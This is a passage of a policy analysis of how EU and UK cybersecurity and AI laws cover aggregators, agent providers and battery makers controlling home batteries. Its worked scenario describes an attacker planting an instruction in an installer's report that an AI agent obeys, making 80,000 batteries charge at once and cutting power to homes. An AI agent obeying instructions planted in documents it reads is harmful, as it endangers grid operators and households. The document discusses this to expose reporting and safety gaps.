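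Transmission operators and the EU DSO Entity develop the thresholds together, outside the regulation's text, and national authorities then identify the companies covered. The thresholds apply to each company separately, so ten aggregators with 400 MW each could all stay below them while using the same agent. A flaw in that agent would expose 4 GW. The code can also cover a critical supplier of digital services, but only if a process above the thresholds depends on that supplier.

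The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with threats other than cyberattacks. Companies that a member state designates under it must assess their risks and protect their sites, and NIS2 then applies to them whatever their size. The designation matters for AI mainly because of the third condition in the Commission's draft guidelines.

### Rules for connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies of any size. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of connected products such as inverters, batteries and chargers must sell them with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Act also covers the manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

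The Act might have prevented some of the 2026 fridge attacks, in which controllers had default passwords or no longer received updates. But it does not require manufacturers to improve products sold before the deadline unless they substantially modify them. Solar systems and batteries can last well over a decade, so many devices without the Act's protections will still be in use in the late 2030s.

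The reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 and also covers older products. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

### Which suppliers may Europe exclude?

None of these laws automatically excludes an inverter because of who made it. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that could change this. The current Act, from 2019, mainly provides for voluntary security certificates. The revision would let the EU restrict the use of high-risk suppliers' equipment in critical sectors, including energy. The revision's firmest rules concern mobile phone networks, so limits on inverters would need a further decision. The proposal creates no duties unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

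Another EU law, the Net-Zero Industry Act, has required governments since 30 December 2025 to apply criteria other than price, including cybersecurity, to part of the renewable capacity they auction. These auctions cover new solar and wind farms but not home systems.

Lithuania has gone further by barring manufacturers from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kW. Its parliament voted for the ban in November 2024. The ban took effect for new installations in May 2025, and existing ones had another year to adapt. Owners may still use Chinese equipment if the manufacturer cannot control it from abroad.

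Lithuania's rule directly addresses the danger that one company's servers could switch off many plants. However, its 100 kW threshold applies to each installation, so the rule does not cover 5 kW home batteries, even if their manufacturer can reach tens of thousands of them.

Europe's access to AI models can also depend on foreign governments. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US order that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order effectively disabled both models for all customers. An aggregator whose agent used one of them would have needed a replacement immediately. NIS2 requires the companies it covers to plan for such interruptions, but a small aggregator might have no plan.

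### A small aggregator in three countries

Suppose an aggregator has 30 employees, an annual turnover of €8 million and one office. It controls 80,000 home batteries in three member states. At 5 kW each, they can supply 400 MW.

The aggregator rents its agent from a software company with 200 employees, which runs it as a cloud service. The batteries come from a European manufacturer with 2,000 employees, and all commands pass through the manufacturer's cloud.

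| Law | Aggregator | Agent's provider | Battery maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Must support its staff's understanding of AI; has further duties only if the agent is high-risk | Same, but with much heavier duties if the agent is high-risk | None for a battery without AI |
| NIS2 | Outside, unless its home country treats it as critical | Probably covered as a cloud or managed service provider | Covered as a maker of electrical equipment |
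| Network code | Only if an authority places it above a threshold | Only if a process above a threshold depends on its service | Same as for the agent's provider |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Only if a member state designates it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only for products under its own name, such as a phone app | Covers software it sells as a product, but generally not a pure cloud service | Covered |

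The aggregator has the fewest duties of the three companies, although it decides what the batteries do. It is too small to fall under NIS2. If one of the three countries designated it as critical, NIS2 would apply and the agent could become high-risk. It is unclear whether the agent would then be high-risk in the other two.

The aggregator's duties could also grow if it built its own agent. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company becomes a provider if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, or substantially modifies such a system. The original provider must then share technical documentation and known weaknesses, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

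Contracts can fill some of the gaps. NIS2 requires the aggregator's larger customers to manage risks from their suppliers, so these customers may demand security measures from the aggregator. A transmission operator that buys reserves from the batteries can also set technical conditions.

### Who must report an attack?

At 6 p.m. one day, all 80,000 batteries start charging at full power. Several local networks overload and thousands of homes lose electricity. Which company has to report the attack depends on how the attacker got in.

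If the attacker exploited a flaw in the batteries or the manufacturer's cloud, the manufacturer has to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the attacker broke into the agent provider's servers, the provider has to report a significant incident under NIS2. In both cases the first warning is due within 24 hours.

The rules are less clear if the attacker planted an instruction in an installer's report and the agent obeyed it. The batteries received valid commands from an authorised sender, so the manufacturer may have no flaw to report. Nobody broke into the provider's servers, and the provider could argue that its service worked normally. The aggregator is too small to be covered by NIS2. It would have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours if the attacker obtained customers' personal data, but that notification might not mention the grid.

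The distribution system operators would probably have to report the outages if they recognised them as a cyber incident. They would see only a sudden rise in demand, though, and might take it for a software error. All the companies could report voluntarily, but the law might not oblige anyone to tell the authorities that an attacker had deceived an AI agent.

If the agent were high-risk, this gap would largely close, because the AI Act would require its provider to report serious incidents. The deadline is normally 15 days, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. But the two-day deadline might not apply to an outage that ended the same evening.

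### What nobody has to do

In this example, none of the five laws expressly requires any of the companies to:

- put a safety gate between the agent and the batteries;
- limit how fast the batteries respond to a remote command;
- test the agent with planted instructions before it controls the whole fleet;
- add up how many megawatts depend on the same agent across different aggregators;
- report an attack on the agent that failed.

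The Cyber Resilience Act has a general requirement that products limit the effects of an incident. A cautious battery maker might add a limit on the rate of change for that reason, but it could also meet the requirement in other ways. Grid connection rules and reserve contracts may also set limits, which differ between countries.

### Too many rules, or too few?

Companies complain that the laws overlap. A large aggregator that a member state has designated as critical might have to report one attack within four hours under the network code, 24 hours under NIS2 and 72 hours under data protection law. If its agent were high-risk, the AI Act could add another deadline. Each report may go to a different authority and use a different definition of an incident, while the same staff are trying to restore service.

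The EU has accepted part of this complaint. In the Omnibus, it acknowledges that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements now also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity article where the two overlap. The AI Act also exempts providers from most of its incident reporting if they already have an equivalent duty under another EU law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single online entry point for reports under several laws, which would save repeated filing.

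Delaying automation can also make the grid less safe. Manual voltage control was too slow to stop the 2025 blackout in Spain, so rules that discourage companies from automating it could do harm. This argument is strongest for fast conventional controls and gives less support to lighter rules for language-model agents, which are too slow to control voltage.

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe's problem is "not regulatory volume but regulatory fit", because its rules are designed for human operators and static software. They want companies to control and record what agents do at runtime. A declaration of conformity made before an agent goes on sale gives little protection against an instruction that someone plants a year later in a document the agent reads.

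Industry's complaint about overlapping laws mostly concerns large firms that several laws cover at once, while the security complaint about gaps mostly concerns small firms that control a lot of equipment. The EU could address both by merging the reports these laws require and basing its thresholds on how much power a company can control. This would be better than extending every existing duty to small aggregators, because a firm with 30 employees could spend much of its security budget on paperwork.

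### How the United Kingdom sets its threshold

The United Kingdom is moving towards a threshold based on power. Its current cybersecurity rules generally cover electricity generators in Great Britain only if they have a capacity of at least 2 GW, which helps to explain why the small generator that hackers stopped in July 2026 had no duty to report. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to companies that can control at least 300 MW of smart appliances such as chargers and batteries.

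The aggregator in the example would exceed that threshold with 400 MW, even though it has only 30 employees. It would have to manage its cyber risks and report serious incidents, sending a first notification within 24 hours. The bill also covers medium-sized and large managed service providers, which might include the company that runs the agent.

The British approach still counts each company separately, so two aggregators with 200 MW each would both stay below the threshold even if they used the same agent.
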